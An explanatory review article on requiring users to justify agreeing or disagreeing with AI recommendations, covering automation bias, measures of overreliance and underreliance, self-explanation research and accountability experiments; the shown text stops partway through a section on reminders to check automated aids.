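# Requiring users to justify agreement or disagreement with AI recommendations

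## What a justification prompt is and how its effect is measured

A justification prompt is a step in an interface that asks the user to write or select a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. For example, when an AI system recommends refusing an insurance claim, the reviewer might have to type a reason before they can accept or reject that recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation is called an override, as is dismissing a system's warning.

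Prompts in use resemble this one to varying degrees. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for revising a short proposal and required one group to write a brief reason for every suggestion they accepted or rejected. Electronic health records can include a prompt for doctors to explain why they are dismissing advice about a patient. The UK Home Office asks immigration officials why they are rejecting an algorithm's recommendation.

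Justification prompts are usually meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. Research on this bias began in aviation and healthcare, long before current AI systems. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased algorithms in hiring, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. They then make errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, following the aid when it is wrong.

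*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alert behaviour raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no software. A justification prompt can't prevent those misses, because without an alert the doctor has nothing to accept or override. It can only help with errors of commission, where the doctor follows bad advice, and with the opposite mistake of dismissing good advice.

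A justification prompt asks for the user's own reasons, while the explanations that many AI systems display give reasons for the system's recommendation, such as the factors that weighed most in a prediction. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies for misplaced reliance that push users to consider the evidence for themselves from those that try to give users a better understanding of the system through explanations or statements of its confidence. Explanations have a mixed record. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people seldom work through each explanation and instead take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. Unlike an explanation, a justification prompt requires a response from the user, although that response may have little substance.

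### Design choices

The design choice with the most obvious consequences is which answer needs a reason. Tao and colleagues used a two-sided prompt, which appears whether the user agrees or disagrees. A one-sided prompt appears for only one of the two answers, usually disagreement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the Home Office tool as one-sided, since officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Record-keeping rules can lead to the same arrangement. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log the cases in which a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. An organisation can keep that log without asking reviewers why they agreed. A designer worried mainly about automation bias might instead ask for a reason only on acceptance.

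A reason can be free text, written in the user's own words, or coded, meaning picked from a list. Coded reasons are quick to enter and easy to count, but the list limits what users can say and may suggest an answer they had not thought of. Some systems combine the two. CDS Hooks, a standard from the health data standards organisation HL7, connects health records to outside services that give clinical advice. A later HL7 list of changes includes a provision that lets the service suggest reasons for not taking its guidance. The record system may also let the clinician add a free-text comment to the coded reason, according to the standard as quoted by Vetter (2020) in *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*.

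A justification prompt can appear before or after the user chooses. If the user writes the reason first, writing it can still change the answer. If the prompt comes afterwards, the user may just defend a decision already made, though someone who cannot think of a reason could go back and reconsider if the interface allows it. The timing of the prompt is separate from whether the user sees the AI's advice before or after forming a first opinion. For example, an interface could take the user's own answer first, then show the recommendation, and ask for a reason only at the end.

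Prompts also differ in who will read the reason. In a health record, the readers may be the doctor's colleagues. This design is called accountable justification when the prompt asks why the doctor is going against guidance. Under CDS Hooks, the service that gave the advice receives feedback on whether the clinician took it. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who assess a "decision log" in which students write 50 to 75 words on each AI output they adopt or decline. In Tao and colleagues' own experiment, students took part anonymously and received no grade, so a poor reason could not count against them.

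Finally, the designer must decide what happens if the field stays blank. A CDS Hooks clause included in the discussion in which Vetter was writing permits a record system to let users override guidance without giving a reason. The service then receives only notice that the override occurred. If the field is compulsory, a user in a hurry can still enter a rote reason, such as a full stop or the first item on the list, which satisfies the prompt but gives no information about the case.

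A justification prompt might improve decisions in two ways. Putting a reason into words may make users think the case through, as in research on self-explanation, and expecting someone to judge that reason may make them more careful, as in research on accountability. The prompt may also do neither and only make one answer take more work, so that users drift towards the other. A two-sided prompt removes most of that imbalance, but it still takes time and may make users doubt the recommendation. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of added time and effort, or of a cue to doubt the suggestions.

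### Reliance and discrimination

Each decision about a recommendation falls into one of four cells.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **User rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Discrimination is how well a user's acceptances and rejections track whether the recommendations are right. Measuring it requires looking at both overreliance and underreliance, because a user can avoid underreliance by accepting everything, or overreliance by rejecting everything, without discriminating at all.

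In an invented example, 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Without a prompt, a user accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The user therefore handles 80 cases correctly, 72 by accepting and 8 by rejecting. The table compares these results with two that a prompt might produce.

| | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Handled correctly (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) |
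|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 72 | 12 | 80 | 1.03 |
| Prompt cuts both kinds of acceptance | 64 | 8 | 76 | 1.09 |
| Prompt cuts only wrong acceptances | 72 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 |

Both prompts reduce overreliance from 12 cases to 8. The prompt that makes the user warier of every recommendation also doubles underreliance, from 8 cases to 16, so the score drops to 76. The prompt that stops only wrong acceptances raises the score to 84. The two prompts would look equally effective in a study that measured only overreliance.

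The last column comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how inclined the person is to give one answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people taking advice from AI. Let H be the share of right recommendations that the user accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. The inclination to accept or reject, called the criterion, is

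c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

and a negative value means that the user leans towards accepting. (In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a negative value means a lean towards rejecting, because the thing to detect there is a flaw.) The warier user in the example has hardly become better at telling good recommendations from bad, with d′ moving from 1.03 to 1.09. What has moved is the criterion, from −0.77 to −0.29. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the case for reporting both quantities, on the ground that two interfaces with the same performance can leave users with different thresholds for accepting evidence.

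General wariness can improve a user's score if enough recommendations are wrong. With the same acceptance rates but 50 wrong recommendations in 100, the wary user's score would rise from 65 to 70. The prompt lowers acceptance of right recommendations by 10 percentage points and of wrong ones by 20, so it raises the score only when more than a third of the recommendations are wrong. This matters when interpreting experiments, which often contain far more errors than a working system would. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, half of the suggestions had a deliberate flaw, and they warn that this is well above the rate at which current models produce such flaws. The relative harm of the two mistakes also matters. In the original example, with 20 wrong recommendations, the wary user avoids 4 wrong acceptances but makes 8 more wrong rejections, which is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance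 does more than twice the harm of a wrong rejection.

Studies differ in which measures they report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Eight used the share of decisions in which the user agreed with the AI, which does not distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement.

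A user who accepts a recommendation may already have held the same view. For this reason, participants in 20 of the 22 experiments answered by themselves before seeing the advice, and could then revise their answers. This let the researchers look at cases where a participant initially disagreed with the AI. Ten experiments reported relative AI reliance, which measures how often participants switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice, and nine reported relative self-reliance, which measures how often they kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice. When the recommendation is shown from the start, as in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, researchers cannot tell whether a participant changed their mind or already agreed.

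When a task has more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong recommendation may still choose a different wrong answer. The invented scores above don't account for this, so they measure how well the user handles recommendations, not how good the final decisions are.

### The background in cognitive forcing

The idea of requiring some effort from people before they accept AI advice owes much to Buçinca and colleagues, who borrowed it from medicine. A "cognitive forcing function" is a step, such as a checklist or diagnostic time-out, that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision. In 2021, they knew of no earlier intervention that was designed specifically to reduce overreliance on AI and had been shown to do so in an experiment.

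Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. In two comparison conditions, participants saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, and in one of these also a statement of confidence when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs delayed it:

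- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it.
- **Update:** they made their own decision first and could then change it.
- **Wait:** they watched a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

None of the three involved giving a reason. The closest example in the paper, from its general discussion of forcing functions, is asking a person to explicitly rule out an alternative. Tao and colleagues cite this work as a basis for their prompt, which adds the written reason. The 2021 results are therefore evidence about interrupting a decision, and only indirect evidence about justifying one.

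When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, participants followed it 64% of the time in the comparison conditions and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised correct choices in these cases from 8% to 27%, but participants were correct 49% of the time on the same questions without AI. For the full decision, which included the replacement ingredient, overreliance was 30% in the comparison conditions and 26% with the forcing designs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

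Overall performance did not improve either. Participants chose the right ingredient to remove in 56% of all cases under the comparison conditions and 57% under the forcing designs. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so a gain of 19 points on those alone should have raised the total by nearly five points. The most likely explanation is that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right, like the wary user in the invented example, although this is a rough inference from adjusted averages and the overall difference could have been due to chance. The benefit also went mostly to participants with a high need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and those participants liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the simpler ones.

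## What learning research shows about explaining an answer to oneself

Self-explanation means putting into one's own words why an answer or a step is right or wrong, to understand it. Most research on it concerns students learning from textbooks and worked examples. This research is the main reason to expect that writing a justification could improve a decision even if nobody reads it. Other research, mostly on confidence and judgement, suggests that writing reasons can also make people surer of a mistake.

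### How explaining can correct a mistake

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) describe a process that starts when a learner connects new information to something they already know, often by inferring what the text leaves unsaid. That inference may conflict with what the learner believed before or with what they read next. If they notice the conflict, they can revise the belief.

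For example, one of their students, an eighth grader, believed that blood goes from the heart to the lungs and from there straight to the rest of the body. He then read that oxygenated blood returns from the lungs to the heart. He corrected his mistake when he explained this sentence, saying that the blood has to go back to the heart before it goes anywhere else, so the heart pumps it a second time.

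Chi and colleagues think self-explanation works best in small pieces. They contrast this with another researcher's interview with a student who had read about blood clots. Asked how a cut heals, the student gave the textbook answer that platelets form a scab. Asked for his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. He could give both accounts because he had never compared them point by point. If a justification prompt asks for one overall reason at the end of a case, a user could likewise repeat the system's account fluently without comparing it with what they know.

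About a quarter of the self-explanations in the 1994 study were incorrect, but this did not seem to harm learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that stating a mistaken idea may even help, because later sentences in the text can contradict it. This benefit depends on the text being correct. An AI recommendation may itself be wrong, and a user explaining it will notice the error only if they know or look up something that conflicts with it.

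### The founding studies

Chi and colleagues first reported the self-explanation effect in *Self-explanations* (1989). Eight college students read part of a physics textbook and then talked through three worked examples, explaining as much or as little as they liked. The four who later did better on the chapter's problems averaged 82% correct and had given 15.3 self-explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8. These figures can't show that explaining caused the better scores, because stronger students may explain more anyway.

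The 1994 study tested this by prompting fourteen eighth graders to explain aloud each sentence of a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system. At 22 points the experimenter also asked what a part of the system was for, and followed up on vague answers. Ten other students read the passage twice without prompts.

The prompted students' test scores rose by 32 percentage points and the other students' by 22. On the harder questions, which required students to infer things the passage did not state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Eight of the 14 prompted students ended with a fully correct picture of the circulation. Two of the nine unprompted students who started without a correct picture ended with one.

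The five prompted students with the highest scores on a standard achievement test gained about as much as the five with the lowest, though both groups were very small. Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, found that their forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A more serious problem is that the prompted students studied for longer, so some of their gain may come from the extra time. They took 2 hours 5 minutes on average, against 1 hour 6 minutes for the others, even though the second reading was supposed to make the times roughly equal. They also had an experimenter beside them who asked what they meant when they were vague, whereas a text field usually accepts anything.

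### Average effects across studies

Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports on self-explanation prompts. On average, prompted learners scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than unprompted learners (g = 0.55). If scores follow a normal curve, the average prompted learner would score higher than about 71% of unprompted learners.

The effect varied with what the prompt asked for. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results by prompt type, and the table gives those most relevant to justification prompts.

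| What the prompt asked learners to do | Average effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualise | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify for another person | 0.43 | 8 |
| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Describe their own understanding | 0.19 | 3 |

Justifying is the closest match to a justification prompt, and its average effect was about half that of conceptualising. The effect was almost the same whether or not the justification was for another person. However, these averages come from separate studies that differed in other ways, so the wording of the prompt may not explain the gap between justifying and conceptualising. For instance, the effect was 0.79 when learners studied a text and 0.48 when they solved problems.

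According to The Psychologist, the low figure for describing one's own understanding makes sense because students can do this without connecting the ideas they are studying. By that reasoning, asking users how sure they are, and why, might help less than asking them about the case itself.

Coded reasons might prompt less thought than free-text ones because they resemble multiple-choice answers. Prompts phrased as questions had an average effect of 0.56 across 36 effect sizes, while multiple-choice prompts had an effect of 0.24. But the multiple-choice figure comes from only two effect sizes, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

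Other reviews are more cautious about the benefits. In *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) found small to moderate gains on mathematics tests given straight after the exercise, but were less sure that prompts reliably help in classrooms. The review *Eliciting explanations* (2016) describes a growing number of studies in which prompts improved some aspects of learning and reduced others.

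### Reasons for and against one's own answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) contains the experiments most directly relevant to the wording of a prompt. Koriat and colleagues studied calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives answers they consider 70% likely to be correct, 70% of those answers are correct. Most people are overconfident. In earlier work cited in the paper, about 20% of the answers people were certain of were wrong.

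In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. For ten more questions, they first had to list every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and their calibration improved markedly.

The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kinds of reasons mattered. Participants answered 30 questions without giving reasons. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote down their reasons and then rated their confidence. One group gave one reason that supported their answer, another gave one that contradicted it, and a third gave one of each.

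Only the group that gave contradicting reasons became significantly better calibrated. The group that gave supporting reasons did almost exactly as well as it had without them. Koriat and colleagues think supporting reasons didn't help because people already look for them when they judge how likely they are to be right. They also argue that the result counts against effort as the cause of the improvement, because writing a supporting reason also takes effort but made no difference.

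More surprisingly, writing one supporting and one contradicting reason did not help significantly. Participants in that group often wrote a contradicting reason that merely qualified the supporting one. To test whether choosing an answer first mattered, Koriat and colleagues asked 44 more people to write a reason for each answer before choosing. This did not help either, though those people may have silently made up their minds before writing. If the same holds for justification prompts, asking users for a reason before they decide may not be enough to keep the decision open.

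Two-sided prompts ask users to justify their decision whether they accept or reject the recommendation, so the reason users give supports what they have decided. The prompts therefore don't make users consider both sides, and the 1980 results suggest that they would do little to correct overconfidence.

Participants found contradicting reasons hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 people asked for them wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues left those 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

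Although calibration improved, the share of correct answers changed only slightly. Participants may just have become less confident in general. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the main reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the main reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues infer that having to give contradicting reasons lowers confidence overall, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. In signal detection terms, that looks more like a shift in the criterion than better discrimination.

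Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* that the few remedies for overconfidence that work may simply hint to people how they should change their confidence ratings, without giving them a better sense of what they know. A user might likewise take the question "why might this be wrong?" as a sign that the recommendation probably is wrong, or that the designers want more rejections.

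### How explaining can mislead

Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) covers experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. Koehler argues that people do this by temporarily assuming that the possibility is true and then judging how well it could account for the evidence. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true raises their confidence in it. In a later paper, Tešić and Hahn also describe research as consistently showing that an explanation for something increases confidence in it.

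This seems to conflict with the 1980 results, in which giving supporting reasons had no effect on confidence. One possible explanation is that Koriat's participants were defending an answer they had just chosen, so they had already thought of reasons for it. Someone who has to explain a possibility they did not come up with may be thinking of reasons for it for the first time. Users do not come up with an AI recommendation either, so having to say why it is right might make them believe it more if they have not yet formed a view. If they had already reached the same conclusion, their confidence might not change.

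Explaining can also draw attention to general patterns at the expense of details. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked 240 people to learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories. Participants could look for a pattern, such as vehicles for cold climates belonging to one category, or memorise each vehicle's unique colour. The pattern always held for some participants, while others saw two vehicles that broke it. After each answer, participants learned the correct category and then either explained why the vehicle might belong to it or said aloud whatever they were thinking.

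When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained failed to classify all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers were better at classifying the features that fitted the pattern and worse at classifying the colours. When the pattern always held, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

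Williams and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment, in which 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Explaining led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions and made no significant difference when they had none. They suggest that a satisfying explanation presents a case as an example of a general pattern, so people who have to explain look for patterns and neglect details that don't fit. Similarly, a reviewer who explains a refusal by writing that late claims usually fail may overlook the hospital letter that makes this claim an exception.

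Williams and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kuhn and Katz (2009), in which students had to explain claims about cause and effect. The students became more likely to justify these claims by describing how the cause might work, and ignored evidence on whether the cause and effect occurred together.

Explaining a preference can also change the criteria people use. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students judge brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. A second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, also included a group that evaluated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler concluded that analysing reasons can focus people on poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating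 many attributes can make people's judgements more moderate, so that they distinguish less between the options.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that people often make satisfactory choices when left alone, but that thinking about reasons can change their minds based on whichever reason is easiest to think of. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI recommendations. Taste in jam is hard to put into words, and agreement with experts is a debatable test of it. An insurance reviewer works from written rules, so a reason that cites those rules may well be the right basis for the decision. The finding seems more relevant to judgements that rest on experience, such as whether an X-ray looks abnormal, where the easiest reason to write down may not be the most important.

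### Asking why a recommendation is right, or why it might be wrong

Together, these studies predict that "why is this right?" and "why might this be wrong?" will have different effects, even though both require a written reason. The first question asks the user to assume that the recommendation is correct and find support for it, which may strengthen their belief in a wrong recommendation. The second asks for evidence against the recommendation, which people tend to neglect.

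This prediction goes beyond what the studies tested, because none of them measured how well people catch another party's errors. Chi and colleagues measured learning from a correct text, while Koriat and colleagues measured people's confidence in quiz answers they gave from memory alone. People may find it easier to criticise a machine's answer than their own, since they have less stake in it. If they also have documents to check, looking for a contradicting reason could lead them to the actual error as well as lower their confidence. The experiment by Tao and colleagues comes closer to the real task because it used flawed AI suggestions.

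An invented case shows how the wording could matter. A homeowner claims for water damage to a kitchen floor. The AI system recommends refusing the claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks and the photographs show old stains. The recommendation is wrong. In a report in the file, a plumber states that a pipe split the night before and that the stains came from an earlier spill.

| Wording of the prompt | What a reviewer might write |
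|---|---|
| Why is this recommendation right? | "The policy excludes gradual leaks and the photos show old stains." |
| Why might this recommendation be wrong? | "The stains may have another cause. Need to check what the plumber found." |
| Give a reason for your decision. | Either of the above, depending on which way the reviewer already leans. |

Both statements in the first answer are true, and the answer would look like a sound reason to anyone who hadn't read the file. But the reviewer can write it without opening the plumber's report. The second wording gives the reviewer a reason to open the report, but they could still skip it and write "some information may be missing", a rote reason that would fit almost any claim.

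A prompt could also ask about a specific fact, such as when the leak began according to each document in the file. This would be closer to the small explanations that Chi and colleagues favour, because the reviewer would have to compare the plumber's account with the system's. But the designer would need to know in advance which facts matter, and a question about dates would not help if the error were about something else.

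Asking users why each recommendation might be wrong could reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. If 80 of 100 recommendations are correct, the prompt makes users look for reasons against good advice 80 times. By Koehler's account, explaining why a recommendation might be wrong means assuming for a moment that it is, which could also raise users' confidence that it is wrong and lead some to reject correct recommendations.

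In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, participants listed reasons for and against each answer. This approach avoids pushing users in one direction, and it improved calibration more than giving a single contradicting reason did. But it took about three minutes per question, and some participants found the timed procedure annoying. A reviewer deciding 60 claims a day would spend about three hours on the lists alone.

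## What accountability experiments show about having to answer for a decision

A written reason can also affect a decision before anyone reads it, if the writer expects someone to read it. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to someone else. In a typical experiment, researchers tell only some participants that they will have to explain their judgements afterwards, for example in an interview. Participants decide before any interview takes place, so a difference between the groups comes from expecting to explain.

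*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain one's conduct to others. An insurance reviewer is responsible for every claim she decides, but she is accountable only if somebody might ask her about it. Some experiments with automated systems only reminded people of their responsibility, and a compulsory text box for justifications may do no more than that.

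### When expecting to explain improves a decision

The standard review, Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), considers when accountability weakens biases in judgement, when it strengthens them and when it makes no difference. It concludes that accountability leads to more careful, self-critical thinking under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to learn that they are accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about how they reach the decision, and they should see its demand for reasons as legitimate.

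The timing matters because someone who knows in advance that they must explain a judgement can still change how they gather and weigh the evidence. In early experiments by Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, accountable participants were less prone to give too much weight to whatever they learned first, and to explain other people's behaviour by character while neglecting circumstances. The first result is encouraging for justification prompts, since an AI recommendation at the top of a file may be the first thing a reviewer reads. But participants in those experiments were judging other people, with no automated advice.

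People who know what their audience wants to hear can satisfy it most easily by agreeing, while those who don't know have to prepare for a range of objections by finding the weak points in their own view. Wilkins points out that it is hard to keep the audience's views unknown in practice, because employees usually know their managers and politicians know something about their voters. An organisation that has paid for an AI system may also have made its opinion of the system fairly clear.

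The legitimacy of a request for an explanation depends partly on whether the question seems worth answering. A doctor may accept having to explain an unusual prescription to a pharmacist, but see no point in explaining a routine one on a form and enter any text that lets them continue.

### How accountability can make a decision worse

Hall (2015) describes a "dark side" of accountability, citing studies that linked it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Three of the ways accountability can go wrong are directly relevant to justification prompts.

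People may conform to their audience. Tetlock's theory, as Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises it, assumes that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* describes a test in which professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. The article contrasts this with laboratory findings, and the difference matters because the participants were doing something close to their own jobs.

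Conformity could make users either more or less likely to follow an AI recommendation. A doctor whose colleagues distrust a diagnostic tool might override it to avoid looking naive. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla consider the opposite case, where managers expect their superiors to value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. Those managers might rely even more on accurate algorithms when they have to account for a decision. But Aghazadeh and colleagues also see a reason to doubt this, since people penalise algorithms more than humans for mistakes, and accountability may make managers look harder at an algorithm's error rate. It is therefore an open question whether accountability always makes users more sceptical of AI, and designers can't assume that it does.

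Accountability can also lead people to defend a choice they have already made. Being asked for reasons gives them a motive to collect support for it, much as the participants who wrote supporting reasons did in the experiments by Koriat and colleagues. This seems to count against prompts that appear after the user has clicked "accept" or "reject", but only the first such prompt is a surprise. From the second case on, users know that they will have to give a reason, so they are accountable before they decide. They may respond by thinking harder, or by learning which answer is easier to justify.

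The last problem is that accountable people may give weight to irrelevant information, as Tetlock and Boettger reported in 1989. Someone who wants to look thorough has a reason to use everything in the file, including irrelevant details. In the invented water-damage claim from the previous section, the plumber's report of a pipe that split overnight should be enough to decide the claim. The file might also show that the homeowner moved in recently and phoned twice to ask about progress. A written reason that covers all three points looks more diligent than one based on the plumber's report alone, but giving weight to the other two can only make the judgement worse.

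A bad AI recommendation is a kind of irrelevant information. A user who expects to explain a decision might feel obliged to consider it and compromise, for example by paying half of a claim that deserves full payment. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Under process accountability, someone judges how a person reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they judge how the decision turned out. Early laboratory studies mostly found better judgement under process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), for instance, found that people who had to explain their procedure made better judgements than people who had to answer for their results. One likely reason is that results depend partly on luck. Pressure to get a good result can make people anxious without giving them guidance on what to do differently.

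A much longer experiment had the opposite result. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. The organisers randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and their lead grew over time. However, process accountability helped forecasters share their knowledge more effectively.

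The length of the tournament may explain the difference. Over ten months, forecasters can see which of their predictions came true and drop the methods that fail. Participants in a one-hour laboratory session cannot do this, so being judged on outcomes puts pressure on them without helping them learn.

Many people who work with AI recommendations are closer to the laboratory participants, because they rarely find out whether they were right. A recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Feedback can also reveal one kind of error more often than another. A homeowner whose claim was wrongly refused may appeal, but one who was paid by mistake is unlikely to complain. If an insurer judged its reviewers by how many of their decisions it later reversed, they could protect themselves by paying every doubtful claim.

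A justification prompt looks like process accountability because users must explain how they reached a decision, but whether it works that way depends on when someone reads the explanations. Supervisors who read them only after a case has gone wrong are judging outcomes. Users then do best to write something that would look defensible later, and "followed system recommendation" may serve that purpose well.

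### Experiments with automated aids

Research on accountability and automation bias began with flight simulations in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes the task her group at the University of Illinois at Chicago gave to students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the right button. An on-screen aid announced these events and recommended what to do.

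In one experiment, an aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students using it knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without an aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

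Students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). If people make mistakes because they have handed the job to the machine, making them answer for the result could stop them from handing it over.

In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied whether students were accountable, and for what. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. A justification prompt on each recommendation can address only commission errors, but a student who expects questions about the whole session has a reason to watch the gauges even when the aid makes no recommendation.

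The experiment also suggests that it matters what people have to answer for. Having to answer for accuracy gives people a reason to check. Many workplaces question staff about speed instead, which gives reviewers a reason to accept recommendations without checking them.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates searched images with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable.

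This pattern could reflect either better discrimination or general wariness, since wariness helps more with an aid that is wrong 40% of the time than with one that is wrong 20% of the time. Accountable participants could have narrowed the gap by trusting both aids less, without getting any better at spotting errors. Ruling this out would require knowing how often they rejected correct advice.

The flight task avoids some of this difficulty because anyone could find the right answer by looking at the gauges, which took only a little attention. A doctor who doubts an AI reading of a scan has nothing to check it against that is always right, so accountability could lead to more checking and still leave the doctor unsure.

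### The airline pilots

The students in these experiments had little at stake. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the same idea with professional pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a false cue. Placing extra demands on some pilots to account for what they did had no significant effect on their performance.

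Mosier and colleagues then sorted the pilots by how accountable they said they felt for their performance and their use of the automation. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

This second result is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned which pilots would face the extra demands, so those two groups should have been alike in other respects, but they could not assign pilots to feel accountable. Pilots who felt accountable may have been more conscientious or better trained to begin with, and so would have checked their instruments anyway. The influence could also run the other way, because a pilot who has just checked everything carefully has good reason to report feeling accountable. The researchers also chose this comparison after the planned one had failed, so the result is more likely to be due to chance.

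Two summaries from 1996 make the evidence look stronger than it is. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) presents accountability as a remedy that the researchers applied to two groups of people, but compares those who felt accountable with those who did not. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarises paired experiments with students and commercial pilots in the same way. A reader who knew only these summaries could easily conclude that imposing accountability had worked on the pilots.

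The pilots may have had little room to improve. They already answer to their airline and to regulators, and their own lives depend on how they fly, so questions from a researcher may have added almost nothing. If so, a justification prompt should have less effect on professionals who already expect scrutiny than on people whose decisions normally go unexamined. Alternatively, professionals' habits may be harder to change than students' habits, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

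When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. They were not necessarily being dishonest, since people often fill gaps in memory with what would normally have happened. A reason written after a decision may therefore describe a check that never took place, and a supervisor reading it would have no way to tell.

### Reminders to check and reminders of responsibility

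Organisations often try something simpler than real accountability, such as a warning on the screen or a notice that the user remains responsible. Skitka tested several such measures on 144 students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

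Neither the "Verify" message nor working with a partner affected either kind of error, although both students in a pair had instructions to monitor the system. The training affected only commission errors.

| What the training told students | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
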